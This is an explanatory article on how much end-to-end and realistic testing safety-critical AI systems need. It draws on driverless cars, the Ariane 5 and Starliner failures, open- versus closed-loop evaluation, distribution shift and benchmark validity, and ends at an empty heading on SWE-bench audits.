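# How Much End-to-End and Realistic Testing Safety-Critical AI Systems Need Before Deployment

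## Kinds of test and the terms used to describe them

An AI system is safety-critical when its failure can kill, injure or do other serious harm. Examples include driverless cars, programs that read medical scans, learned parts of aircraft controls, and AI agents (language models that act through software tools) with access to real computer systems. Developers test such systems before release to find out how they will behave once people depend on them. Testing can mean anything from scoring a program on a folder of stored photographs to sending a car across a city with passengers and nobody at the wheel. These activities support different conclusions, so how much testing a system needs depends a good deal on which kind is meant. A driverless car goes through almost all of them, so this section uses one to explain most of the terms.

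### From stored photographs to driving without a driver

The car in this example carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software turns their signals into a picture of the surrounding objects, predicts how those objects will move, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Most of the details below come from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project.

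Engineers test an image-recognition network on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare one system with another. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives two examples. CURE-TSR is a collection of traffic-sign images in good and harsh conditions, and a network trained only on the clear stop signs has trouble with the others. RobustBench measures how often a network still classifies an image correctly after someone has altered it to fool the network. At the time of the report, researchers had not got much beyond 70 percent. Both are component tests, which examine one part of a system on inputs that the tester supplies. Their scores measure the network's performance but don't show whether a car using the network would stop at a sign. The car might stop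 even if the network misses the sign, because a stored map already marks the junction, or it might fail to stop because the network recognises the sign half a second too late.

Next the engineers connect recognition, prediction and planning, and let the software drive through simulated streets. This is an integration test, which tests two or more parts connected as they will be in use. The simplest version replays a recorded drive. Replay is an open-loop test, meaning that the tester fixes the inputs in advance. If the software brakes, the recorded van behind it does not react. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, so the simulated van may brake too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this difference as the reason replay is not enough.

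Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator in which a text prompt sets the weather and the time of day, and generative models then produce synthetic camera and lidar data for the scene. The simulator, the driving software and the program that grades the driving all derive from one large model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but a kind of object that the model represents badly could be missing from both the simulated street and the grading. That would add to the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding physical one.

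The tests described so far don't use the car's hardware. A hardware-in-the-loop test is still an integration test, but it adds the real onboard computer, which engineers connect to equipment that imitates the sensors' electrical signals. The computer sends its steering and braking commands to a mathematical model that calculates how the vehicle would move, and the equipment updates its signals to match. This can reveal delays that never appear on a data-centre machine. It also lets engineers check how the computer responds to a failed camera before they try it at motorway speed.

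An end-to-end test covers the complete system, from its real inputs to the effects of its actions. Engineers can run one by driving the complete car on a closed track, where its cameras receive real light and its tyres grip or slide on real tarmac. The test staff still decide who steps into the road and when.

Testing on public roads exposes a car to unscripted traffic, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts it among the most direct measures of a car's performance. At first, a trained safety driver sits ready to take over. Waymo had just reached this stage with a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in July 2026 (*From the road*, 2026). The safety driver protects the public, but after a takeover nobody knows what the car would have done, so developers estimate it by simulation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes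 a predicted collision rate that combines actual collisions and near misses with simulations of how events would otherwise have gone. A figure from supervised road testing can therefore depend partly on simulation.

The last stage is to remove the safety driver. In the same July post, Waymo announced driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with its own employees as the first passengers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reported that by 1 September Waymo was opening rides to the public in San Diego, Tampa and Colorado. Driverless rides come close to an operational test, a test of the complete system by its intended users in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. Employees are imperfect stand-ins for the public because they know the service and are presumably more forgiving.

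Waymo holds that neither simulated nor supervised miles can replace driverless ones. The company has an interest in this claim because it has driven more than 200 million driverless miles and very few competitors have comparable experience. But it makes the fair point that a person at the wheel, or a simulation, may remove the difficulty from an awkward situation without anyone noticing, so the situation is never recorded.

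A car goes through these stages of testing more than once. According to Favarò and colleagues, each Waymo approval covers one configuration of hardware and software on one vehicle platform for one use, such as ride-hailing. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how, for each new city, the company compares the car's driving with a proven baseline and makes adjustments where local conditions call for them. Regulators have settled on much the same stages. A proposed UN regulation on automated driving requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' index of vehicle rules. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria.

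In the car industry, "end-to-end" also describes a design in which a single neural network turns camera pixels into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, criticised competitors' reliance on such designs in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's cars have a separate layer of software that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Testers can run an end-to-end test on a car built from many modules, and they can run a component test on a single-network car by feeding the network stored images. However, the single-network design limits which component tests are available, because it has few internal points at which an engineer could check an intermediate result.

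### Verification and validation, developmental and operational testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose safely. The National Academies describe this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system. Suppose a specification requires a self-driving taxi to detect pedestrians at 80 metres in daylight, and the taxi passes verification by doing so in every trial. If it also operates at night, it may still be unfit for its purpose. More daylight trials will not reveal this, because the defect is in the specification, which does not cover night driving.

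Waymo's review before each release includes both verification and validation. According to Favarò and colleagues, engineers attach explicit, measurable checks to every requirement, and reviewers assess the risk of each requirement that lacks a passing result and track any risk they judge to be above "Very Low". Results from other kinds of test, and from cars already in service, can also show that a requirement is wrong or missing, and this feedback serves as validation. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

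Military programmes distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes the traditional practice. Developmental testing helps engineers with the design and checks technical performance against the specification and contract. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, and for aircraft it focuses on safety of flight. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. An aircraft that fails its operational tests goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes into service.

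Developmental testing corresponds closely, but not exactly, to verification, and operational testing to validation. A test pilot who takes a new aircraft to the limit of its speed is doing developmental testing, yet the test is end-to-end because the whole aircraft is in the air. It is not an operational test because there is no ordinary crew with a mission to fly.

The Air Force committee judged that the strict sequence does not work for AI. Developers have to retrain a model as conditions change, and the committee was certain that models in service would meet conditions absent from their training data. A retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed, so it needs technical testing again, after the strict sequence would have ended that phase. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life and aircraft to record their sensor data in a form suitable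 for retraining. It objected to the strict separation of the two phases, but testing is still needed to find out whether ordinary crews can use the system.

### Where a system should work, and what it will meet there

Every test result holds for some range of conditions. In driving, engineers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather and speeds, as its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A car limited to motorways in daylight and good weather has a narrow domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, gives a taxonomy for specifying these domains. It applies mainly to cars that drive themselves within limits, since the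 domain of a car at the highest level of automation would be unlimited.

BSI (2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real-world conditions a system may meet where it is deployed, some of which can lie outside the design domain. Denver has snow, for example, and Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo prepared its software for winter with runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. A developer who left snow out of the design domain would need a car that detects snow and does not drive in it. The National Academies point out that such a detector may itself rely on a learned component with its own errors.

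An operational design domain lists conditions but not how often they occur. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. If, to use invented figures, a car mishandles one in 100 snow-covered junctions and one in 100,000 clear ones, its overall error rate depends on how many of the junctions it crosses have snow on them. In a city where 1 percent do, the rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 11 errors in 100,000 junctions. In a city where 10 percent do, it is about 101. Errors are about nine times as frequent in the second city, although the car and its domain are the same. A failure rate therefore means little without the profile it was measured under. Test mileage also has a profile, which on a closed track depends on the situations the staff choose to stage.

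### Why learned components need more testing and gain less from it

Besides testing, conventional engineering relies on a written functional specification for each component, and for some software engineers can prove mathematically that the program satisfies its specification. Both specifications and proofs provide less assurance for learned components.

Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so engineers train a network on labelled images. According to the National Academies, these training examples take the place of the specification. The examples are always an incomplete specification, because no one can collect every camera image in combination with every possible lidar reading. Safety between the examples depends on the assumption of smoothness, that an input between two known inputs should produce a response between the two known responses. Some learning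 algorithms have difficulty satisfying this assumption.

Formal methods also have limits. They can prove that a network resists some attacks, such as those that change an image's pixels by less than a stated total amount, but they cover only a narrow class of changes and do not scale to large, deep networks. It is also unclear how to state formally that a picture contains a car, which is the property one would most like to prove. The Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing to check whether the data cover the domain, estimate error rates, and find what the network has learned wrongly.

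The test results are also harder to trust. One network meant to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, the bears in them also stand in snow, and the network scores well by detecting the snow. The Academies recommend altering the backgrounds to see whether the answers change, and having a separate team collect the test data.

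Better test data cannot fully solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. A car on an open road will meet objects that were not in its training data, so it needs a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. Engineers test the detector by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether they set off the alarm. The resulting error rate is valid only if those objects are representative of the new ones the car will meet later, and the Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment. A larger test of the same sort measures the error rate on the chosen objects more precisely but still depends on the assumption that they are representative.

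### Two variables behind the word "realistic"

"Realistic" testing can mean including more of the system or matching the conditions of use more closely. Testers can change either without the other. Scoring a recognition network on photographs taken last week in Denver tests a single component under fairly realistic conditions. Having a complete car brake for a foam pedestrian on a track tests the whole system in a staged scene. Similarly, an exam on computer security tests a language model alone. Running that model in an isolated copy of a company's network, with its tools and permissions but with invented employees, tests nearly the whole system under artificial conditions.

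| Test of the car | How much of the system is present | How closely conditions match use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark images | Recognition network | Fixed images, possibly of real streets; nothing reacts |
| Closed-loop simulation | Driving software | Synthetic streets; traffic reacts |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and onboard computer | Imitated sensor signals and a modelled vehicle |
| Closed track | Complete car | Real physics, staged events |
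| Public road with safety driver | Complete car, plus a person who will later be absent | Real traffic |
| Driverless, employees only | Complete car and taxi service | Real traffic, unrepresentative passengers |

A silent trial runs a system on live inputs without letting its outputs affect anything. It does not fit neatly into this order because the system receives the inputs it would in actual use but takes no actions, so other people have nothing to respond to.

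The distinction matters when two tests give different results. The car is the same on the closed track and the supervised public road, so if it does worse on the road, engineers can look for the cause in the traffic, the weather or the streets. A developer who goes straight from simulation to the public road changes both the system being tested and its environment. If the car then does worse, the result alone does not show whether the hardware or the unscripted traffic is responsible.

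## Why tests of the parts do not replace a test of the whole system

A developer can cheaply run millions of component tests before the complete car exists. But even if every part passes separately, the assembled car may not be safe. The argument for this has three premises.

Passing every component test does not establish that a system is safe, because safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. A planner cannot injure anyone until engineers connect it to brakes and wheels, and whether a braking command is safe depends on the ice on the road and the lorry behind. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, gives the example of a stable controller that accurately carries out an unsafe objective. Component tests also use only inputs that testers imagined or collected, while connected parts send each other different ones, including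 errors, delays and combinations that no tester included.

A safety claim based on component tests also needs a premise about how the parts work together, which those tests cannot establish. This does not mean that the system is unsafe or that component tests are worthless.

### A planner, a detector and a flicker

An example with invented figures shows how a fault can escape the tests of both parts. A driverless car has a detector, which finds pedestrians in camera images, and a planner, which decides when to brake. The planner's engineers test it on clean input, in which every pedestrian appears in every frame, and it passes every test. But in 1 percent of encounters with pedestrians, the real detector loses the pedestrian for a few frames and then reports her again. The planner treats her as a new person with no history of movement, and in 20 percent of these encounters it brakes too late.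 The car therefore brakes too late in 0.2 percent of all encounters (0.01 × 0.20), or about 20 times a day for a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day.

The planner's test record is perfect, and the detector's looks good because its engineers score it frame by frame. If each encounter lasts 50 frames and flicker makes the detector miss 5 of them in 1 percent of encounters, it misses 0.1 percent of all frames and scores 99.9 percent. Another detector could get the same score without the late braking that the first one causes, if it missed frames one at a time, so briefly that the planner never lost track of anyone.

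The National Academies found that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors cannot capture everything and partly because the methods are statistical. Designers set a learned component's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more training data against the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the system. For example, the score a detector needs to pass depends on an assumption about how the planner will handle the remaining errors. Engineers have to run the two together to check that assumption.

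### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why. It is the report of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, an independent board that the European and French space agencies appointed.

The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried an active unit and a backup, with identical hardware and software. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligns the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold, which had been useful once, in 1989. Running the function after lift-off had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use the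 same software.

Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. The alignment function calculated a value that depended on this speed, and the value grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

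Both units stopped their processors, as their specification required after any error of this kind. Stopping is reasonable after a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but it is useless when the backup runs the same software on the same data.

Two tests could have exposed the fault, but the project ran neither. In one, a component test, engineers would have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals that matched the planned Ariane 5 flight. The supplier had rigorously tested the unit against conditions such as heat and vibration, but never with an Ariane 5 trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

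The other was a closed-loop simulation of the whole flight with the real units connected. The project ran a large number of such simulations, with much of the real equipment present, but software models stood in for the inertial units. The original plan had been to include the real ones. In 1992 the project dropped them, for four reasons:

- The units already counted as fully qualified on their own.
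- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check how accurately the rocket would navigate.
- Engineers can make a model fail on demand, but not the real equipment.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. A system simulation is supposed to verify the whole system for its particular application, so the project should not have assumed that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units. The Board would have accepted a somewhat less accurate simulation to include them, since engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

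A better component test would also have found the Ariane 5 fault, so it is not a pure example of parts that fail only in combination. But someone would first have had to realise that the trajectory mattered to the alignment software and include it in that test. The whole-flight simulation already contained the trajectory, so connecting the real units would have tested them on it even if nobody suspected a problem.

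### Starliner

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The capsule was supposed to dock with the International Space Station but never reached it, and it came close to a much worse outcome on the way home.

The Starliner capsule set its clock from its Atlas V rocket's computer hours before launch, when it should have done so during the final countdown. The clock was wrong by 11 hours, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software skipped a scheduled engine firing because, by its clock, the time for it had long passed. Ground controllers commanded the firing manually, but the capsule had already burned too much fuel to reach the station.

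Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports how John Mulholland, Boeing's Starliner manager, explained the missing test. Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had ended their joint simulations when the capsule separated from the rocket. The skipped firing was due about half an hour after lift-off, so a somewhat longer run would have shown the fault. Nobody on the team had recognised how much depended on the clock. Boeing had also divided the mission into segments and tested each separately, because a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours. Mulholland called this a common industry practice (NASASpaceflight, 2020) and denied that the team had taken shortcuts.

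The clock fault led engineers to review the rest of the software during the flight, and they found a second error. Shortly before re-entry, the capsule discards its service module, which carries the main thrusters. The controller for those thrusters came from another programme's design and lacked the correct map of thrusters and valves, so the discarded module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. NASA's safety advisory panel said the error could have caused a "catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel*. Boeing had tested this part of the mission with an emulator, a software stand-in, because the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters. The emulator also lacked the correct map. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory, so engineers could rerun the sequence on it and send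 the capsule a correction before it returned.

Mulholland was defending his own programme, but the official review agreed with him about the tests. NASA reported that the joint NASA and Boeing team called for better end-to-end testing, with emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover such faults. The team's final list had 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), one was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not done before this flight. "End-to-end" here means a run through the whole mission on the ground, which is a large integration test in the first section's terms because no spacecraft flies.

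Even a complete ground test would probably have missed the flight's third problem. Starliner failed 37 times to lock on to NASA's relay satellites, and 36 of those failures happened over northern Europe and Russia. The review team traced the failures to radio interference, which a test in a US laboratory would not include unless someone knew to add it.

Like Ariane 5, Starliner relied on parts with a good history. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by NASA's inspector general, found that the agency was at first overconfident in Boeing, partly because Starliner used components that had flown before. Flight tests since 2020 have uncovered helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute anomalies. The inspector general does not expect Starliner to be certified for crews before 2027.

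### "Test as you fly"

Aerospace engineers have a rule for this, "test as you fly", which NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center includes among its standing rules for flight systems. It requires engineers to test the equipment that will fly, in its flight configuration, through the sequence of events it will go through in flight. No project can do this completely. The Ariane Board acknowledged, for instance, that a test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all three directions. The rule therefore also requires engineers to list and justify every difference between a test and the flight.

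The Ariane Board allowed engineers to replace a part with a simulator when they cannot include or fully exercise the real one, but only after carefully checking that earlier tests have covered everything the replacement leaves out. The inertial units did not meet this condition, since no earlier test had included the trajectory. Boeing's emulator did not meet it either, because nobody had compared its thruster map with the one the flight required. The Starliner reviewers asked for as much of the available flight hardware as possible in each pre-flight run, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). NASA's safety panel then applied the lesson to the Artemis moon programme and urged the agency to build the means to test all of its flight computers together, including those of the launch company (NASASpaceflight's *ASAP urges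 NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (2020)).

A list of exceptions would probably have helped Boeing. An entry such as "The joint simulation stops at separation" might have led someone to ask what happens next. It is less clear that a list would have saved Ariane 5, because its engineers already knew about their exception and had four reasons for it. The reasons were sound but incomplete, and the reviewers accepted them. The Board recommended that such reviews include outside experts, who would examine the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that checks had been done.

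### Driving networks in open-loop and closed-loop tests

Both accidents involved conventional software. A test of a learned driving system can mislead even when it includes the complete network, if the network's actions do not affect its next input.

Suppose each decision by a driving network leaves the car 1 centimetre further left than a human driver would have. In an open-loop test, each new image comes from a recording in which a human kept to the middle of the lane, so the tester records an error of only 1 centimetre each time. In a closed-loop test, the errors accumulate. At ten decisions a second, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds unless the network corrects itself. The network also receives images from positions the human driver never took, which may be missing from its training data.

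Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models*, measured how closely a range of networks matched recorded driving, then let them drive in a simulator. Two networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing the recorded data and the error measure more carefully made scores on recorded driving a better guide to how well a network would drive.

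Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that large errors in their open-loop tests always led to serious safety violations in closed-loop tests, but many closed-loop violations had no counterpart in the open-loop tests. On this evidence, open-loop tests give good reason to reject a network that does badly but only weak reason to accept one that does well.

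*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. nuPlan scores planners from 0 to 100 on an open-loop test, which measures how closely their plans match what the human driver did, and on a closed-loop test, in which their plans move the car. A small neural network that predicted the human driver's path scored about 86 in the open-loop test but only about 50 in the closed-loop test. A planner based on hand-written rules scored about 42 in the open-loop test and above 90 in the closed-loop test. A team that relied on the open-loop score would have chosen the planner that drove worse. Part of the reason is that a planner loses open-loop points for taking a different path from the human, even if that path is equally safe.

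These tests were simulated, and the planners in the nuPlan comparison received the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The results therefore concern the value of feedback in a test, not how well a simulator predicts real driving. Still, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, also reports that open-loop and closed-loop evaluations can disagree about which inputs cause failures.

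### A language model and the software around it

When a language model acts as an agent, software called a harness controls what text the model receives, keeps a record of earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. Yet developers usually report benchmark scores as if they belonged to the model alone.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tester gives one model 100 puzzles that each take several hundred steps. The first harness passes only the last 20 steps back to the model, so the model repeats attempts that have already failed and solves 60 puzzles. The second harness adds a running summary of everything tried so far, and the same model solves 90.

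Each figure measures the model together with a particular harness, so someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the figure for the harness they will use. The puzzles measure ability rather than safety, but safety tests have the same problem. A laboratory might find that a model with a simple harness cannot break into a computer network. That result does not cover the same model if a customer later connects it to software that keeps better track of its progress.

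### What component tests do better

Engineers have good reasons to prefer component tests. A complete system becomes available late in a project, when changes are expensive. Testing it ties up equipment that other teams need, as happened with Boeing's thruster controller. Failures in a complete system are also harder to trace. If a car brakes too late, the fault could be in the detector, the planner, the computer or the brakes.

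A whole-system test is also a poor way to find some faults. In the flicker example, the car fails in 0.2 percent of encounters, so engineers who ran 100 end-to-end encounters would have about an 82 percent chance (0.998^100) of seeing no failures. If they instead fed 100 flickering encounters directly to the planner, they could expect about 20 failures, a hundred times as many as the end-to-end test would average, but they would have to know about the flicker first.

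The usual reply is that whole-system tests reveal faults, which component tests can then locate. Starliner's flight revealed a clock error that no earlier test had shown, and a rerun of a single sequence on the real controller then located the thruster-map error. The two kinds of test can also improve each other. Engineers can connect the detector and the planner in an integration test as soon as both exist, record the detector's real output, and add those recordings to the planner's own tests. Because this testing starts early, it partly answers the objection about lateness.

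The objection about cost looks weaker after a failure. A 25-hour computer run must have seemed extravagant to Boeing in 2019, but after the failure, the company announced in April 2020 that it would repeat the entire orbital flight at no cost to the government (*CST-100 Update* (2020)). Nobody can know beforehand which long tests will be worth running, but any estimate of their value should include the cost of the failures they might prevent.

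Whole-system tests cannot replace some component tests. The Ariane engineers were right that a simulated unit can be made to fail on demand but a real one cannot, so tests of how a system handles broken parts will often need simulated parts.

### When evidence about parts can be combined

Someone who knew both rates from tests of the parts could calculate the 0.2 percent figure without driving the car, but it is correct only if the 20 percent was measured in the kind of encounter in which flicker occurs. If the detector flickers mostly at dusk, when pedestrians also come into view later, the planner might fail in 50 percent of those encounters, and the true rate would be 0.5 percent. The rate for the system is P(flicker) × P(failure given flicker), and a test on flickering input in broad daylight does not measure the second term.

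Dependence between failures matters even more for backups. Suppose each of two inertial units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. If every failure comes from a design error in their shared software, the chance of losing both is still 1 in 1,000, so the backup adds no protection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that seemingly redundant components may also share communication links, calibration or power supplies.

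Engineers also need evidence about the connections between parts. They can rely on a component's test record when its inputs in use stay within the range the tests covered. The Ariane Board therefore recommended that engineers make every restriction on the use of a piece of equipment explicit, and that they identify and check the code's assumptions about the values it will receive. Ariane's engineers had done part of this. They identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was wrong for the value that depended on horizontal speed, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

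A range check is easy to state for a number such as horizontal speed, but a camera image has no comparable range. A street scene can differ from a detector's training data even when every pixel has an ordinary value. The National Academies recommend that learned components report calibrated uncertainty along with their answers, so that about 70 percent of the objects given a 70 percent probability of being pedestrians are in fact pedestrians. The planner can then slow the car for uncertain detections, and engineers can test the planner on both uncertain and clean input. But the calibration holds only if the data used to calibrate the detector resemble what the car will meet in use.

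## How test conditions differ from conditions of use

Even if nobody alters a pedestrian detector, it can lose its calibration and its failure rate can change in a new city because the streets look different from those in its calibration data. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Developers can correct for some kinds of shift with arithmetic, but others require new tests.

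### The failure rate as a weighted sum

The earlier calculation for snow-covered junctions was a weighted average, and the same method works for any number of situations. Suppose every case falls into exactly one of n situations. If situation i makes up a share pᵢ of the cases in use, and the system fails in a proportion fᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

The shares pᵢ are the operational profile. To take invented figures, a driverless car mishandles 0.1 percent of its encounters with pedestrians by day and 2 percent of those in night rain, and for simplicity it meets pedestrians in no other conditions. The developer's tests consist of 95 percent daytime encounters and 5 percent night rain, so the measured failure rate is

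0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

The car then goes into service in a wet city where many people take taxis home in the evening. There, 30 percent of encounters happen in night rain, and the rate is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%

In the city, the car fails more than three times as often as in the tests. But if the engineers recorded the conditions of every test, they can calculate this failure rate before any car reaches the city. They replace each condition's share of the tests with its share of driving in the city, a method statisticians call reweighting.

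Reweighting works only if the engineers know the new shares and the failure rate within each situation stays the same. "Night rain" may mean drizzle in the test city and downpours in the new one, and the 2 percent failure rate would then no longer apply. The engineers could split the category into light and heavy rain, but each half would contain fewer tests. Even the undivided category may contain too few tests for a reliable estimate. In 10,000 test encounters, 500 would be in night rain, with about 10 failures. Those 10 failures would account for 0.6 percentage points of the 0.67 percent failure rate estimated for the new city. If the true night-rain rate were 3 percent, the rate in the new city would be 0.97 percent.

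Learned systems are prone to this kind of imbalance. The National Academies explain that learning algorithms usually minimise the average error over all the training data, which often leads to more mistakes in rare cases. Errors then increase wherever those cases are common. This frequently happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital, then install it in one that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

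The Academies propose that engineers set a separate accuracy target for each scenario and collect training data to meet it. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so a car that fails in at most 0.2 percent of encounters in every situation will fail in at most 0.2 percent overall, however often each situation occurs. For the car in the example, the same reasoning guarantees only that the overall failure rate will be at most 2 percent.

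### Situations missing from the tests

Suppose that 1 percent of encounters in the new city happen in snow and that the tests included none. Snow then adds 0.01 times an unknown failure rate to the overall rate. If the other encounters keep their 70/30 mix, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.66 percent, if the car never fails in snow, to 1.66 percent, if it always does. Reweighting cannot narrow this range because the tests did not measure a failure rate in snow. The developer has to test in snow or keep the car off the road when it snows. If nobody thought of snow, the developer would not know that the range was too narrow.

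The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift. Training data may leave out part of the operational design domain or come from a simulator that differs from reality, or the frequency of situations may change. Reweighting can correct only for a change in frequency. In one of the Academies' examples, the success rate of a robot that picks up objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Reweighting results from the old gripper would not give the success rate with the new one.

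Conditions can also shift slowly after release. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force report, mentions dirt building up on sensors, gradual changes in the landscapes that satellites photograph, and updates to a sensor's software. The committee considered such shifts hard to detect and found that AI models cannot reliably recognise inputs unlike their training data. A system may therefore end up operating outside the conditions it was tested in without giving any warning.

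### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

A tester who wants to find the car's faults should test it in night rain. A thousand encounters there would produce about 20 failures to study, compared with about 2 in a thousand encounters from the original test mix. But the 2 percent failure rate is specific to night rain, so it would not be the car's overall rate in a city that also has daylight or dry weather.

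The difference grows when testers search for failures. They might combine rain with dark clothing and oncoming headlights, keep the combinations that cause problems and vary them further. If the car fails in 40 percent of the resulting cases, that figure depends largely on the testers' skill and persistence, and a better team would report a higher one for the same car. Fixing half of these failures may hardly change the failure rate in use, because the fixed combinations may almost never occur.

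Estimating the failure rate requires test cases that represent actual use, including the many uneventful ones. Such a test is a poor way to find rare faults, so developers also need tests that target those faults. They cannot pool the results of the two kinds of test into one percentage.

Testers can still use results on hard cases in an estimate if they choose the cases at random from a defined situation and know how common that situation is. The night-rain figure meets both conditions. A failure found by searching shows that a fault exists, which may be reason enough to stop a release, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur.

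### What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark score measures how well a system performs on the benchmark's own tasks, according to its scoring rule. That is often enough to compare two versions of a system or to notice that an update has broken something. Inferring performance in use from the score also requires that the tasks resemble those in use, that the system did not see the answers in training, and that the scoring recognises a correct answer.

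Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied the idea to language models by having 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and about 41 percent used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. At least 27 percent took tasks from whatever sources were readily available, while only 17 percent did any random sampling.

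The review gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with large numbers, so a model's score on these questions does not predict how well it will do engineering calculations. In the formula, large numbers have zero weight in the test and substantial weight in use.

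A benchmark can also measure something other than its stated subject. About 21 percent of those reviewed required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose points for layout despite knowing the answer. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Two developers could both report high scores for harmlessness and mean different things. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

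These percentages are approximate because they rest on judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also covered conference papers published up to 2024, which leaves out tests that developers keep private. Even so, so few benchmarks include complete real-world tasks that a different panel would be unlikely to reach a much more favourable conclusion. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also warns reviewers that wide use of a benchmark does not make it valid for a given purpose.

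### The SWE-bench audits

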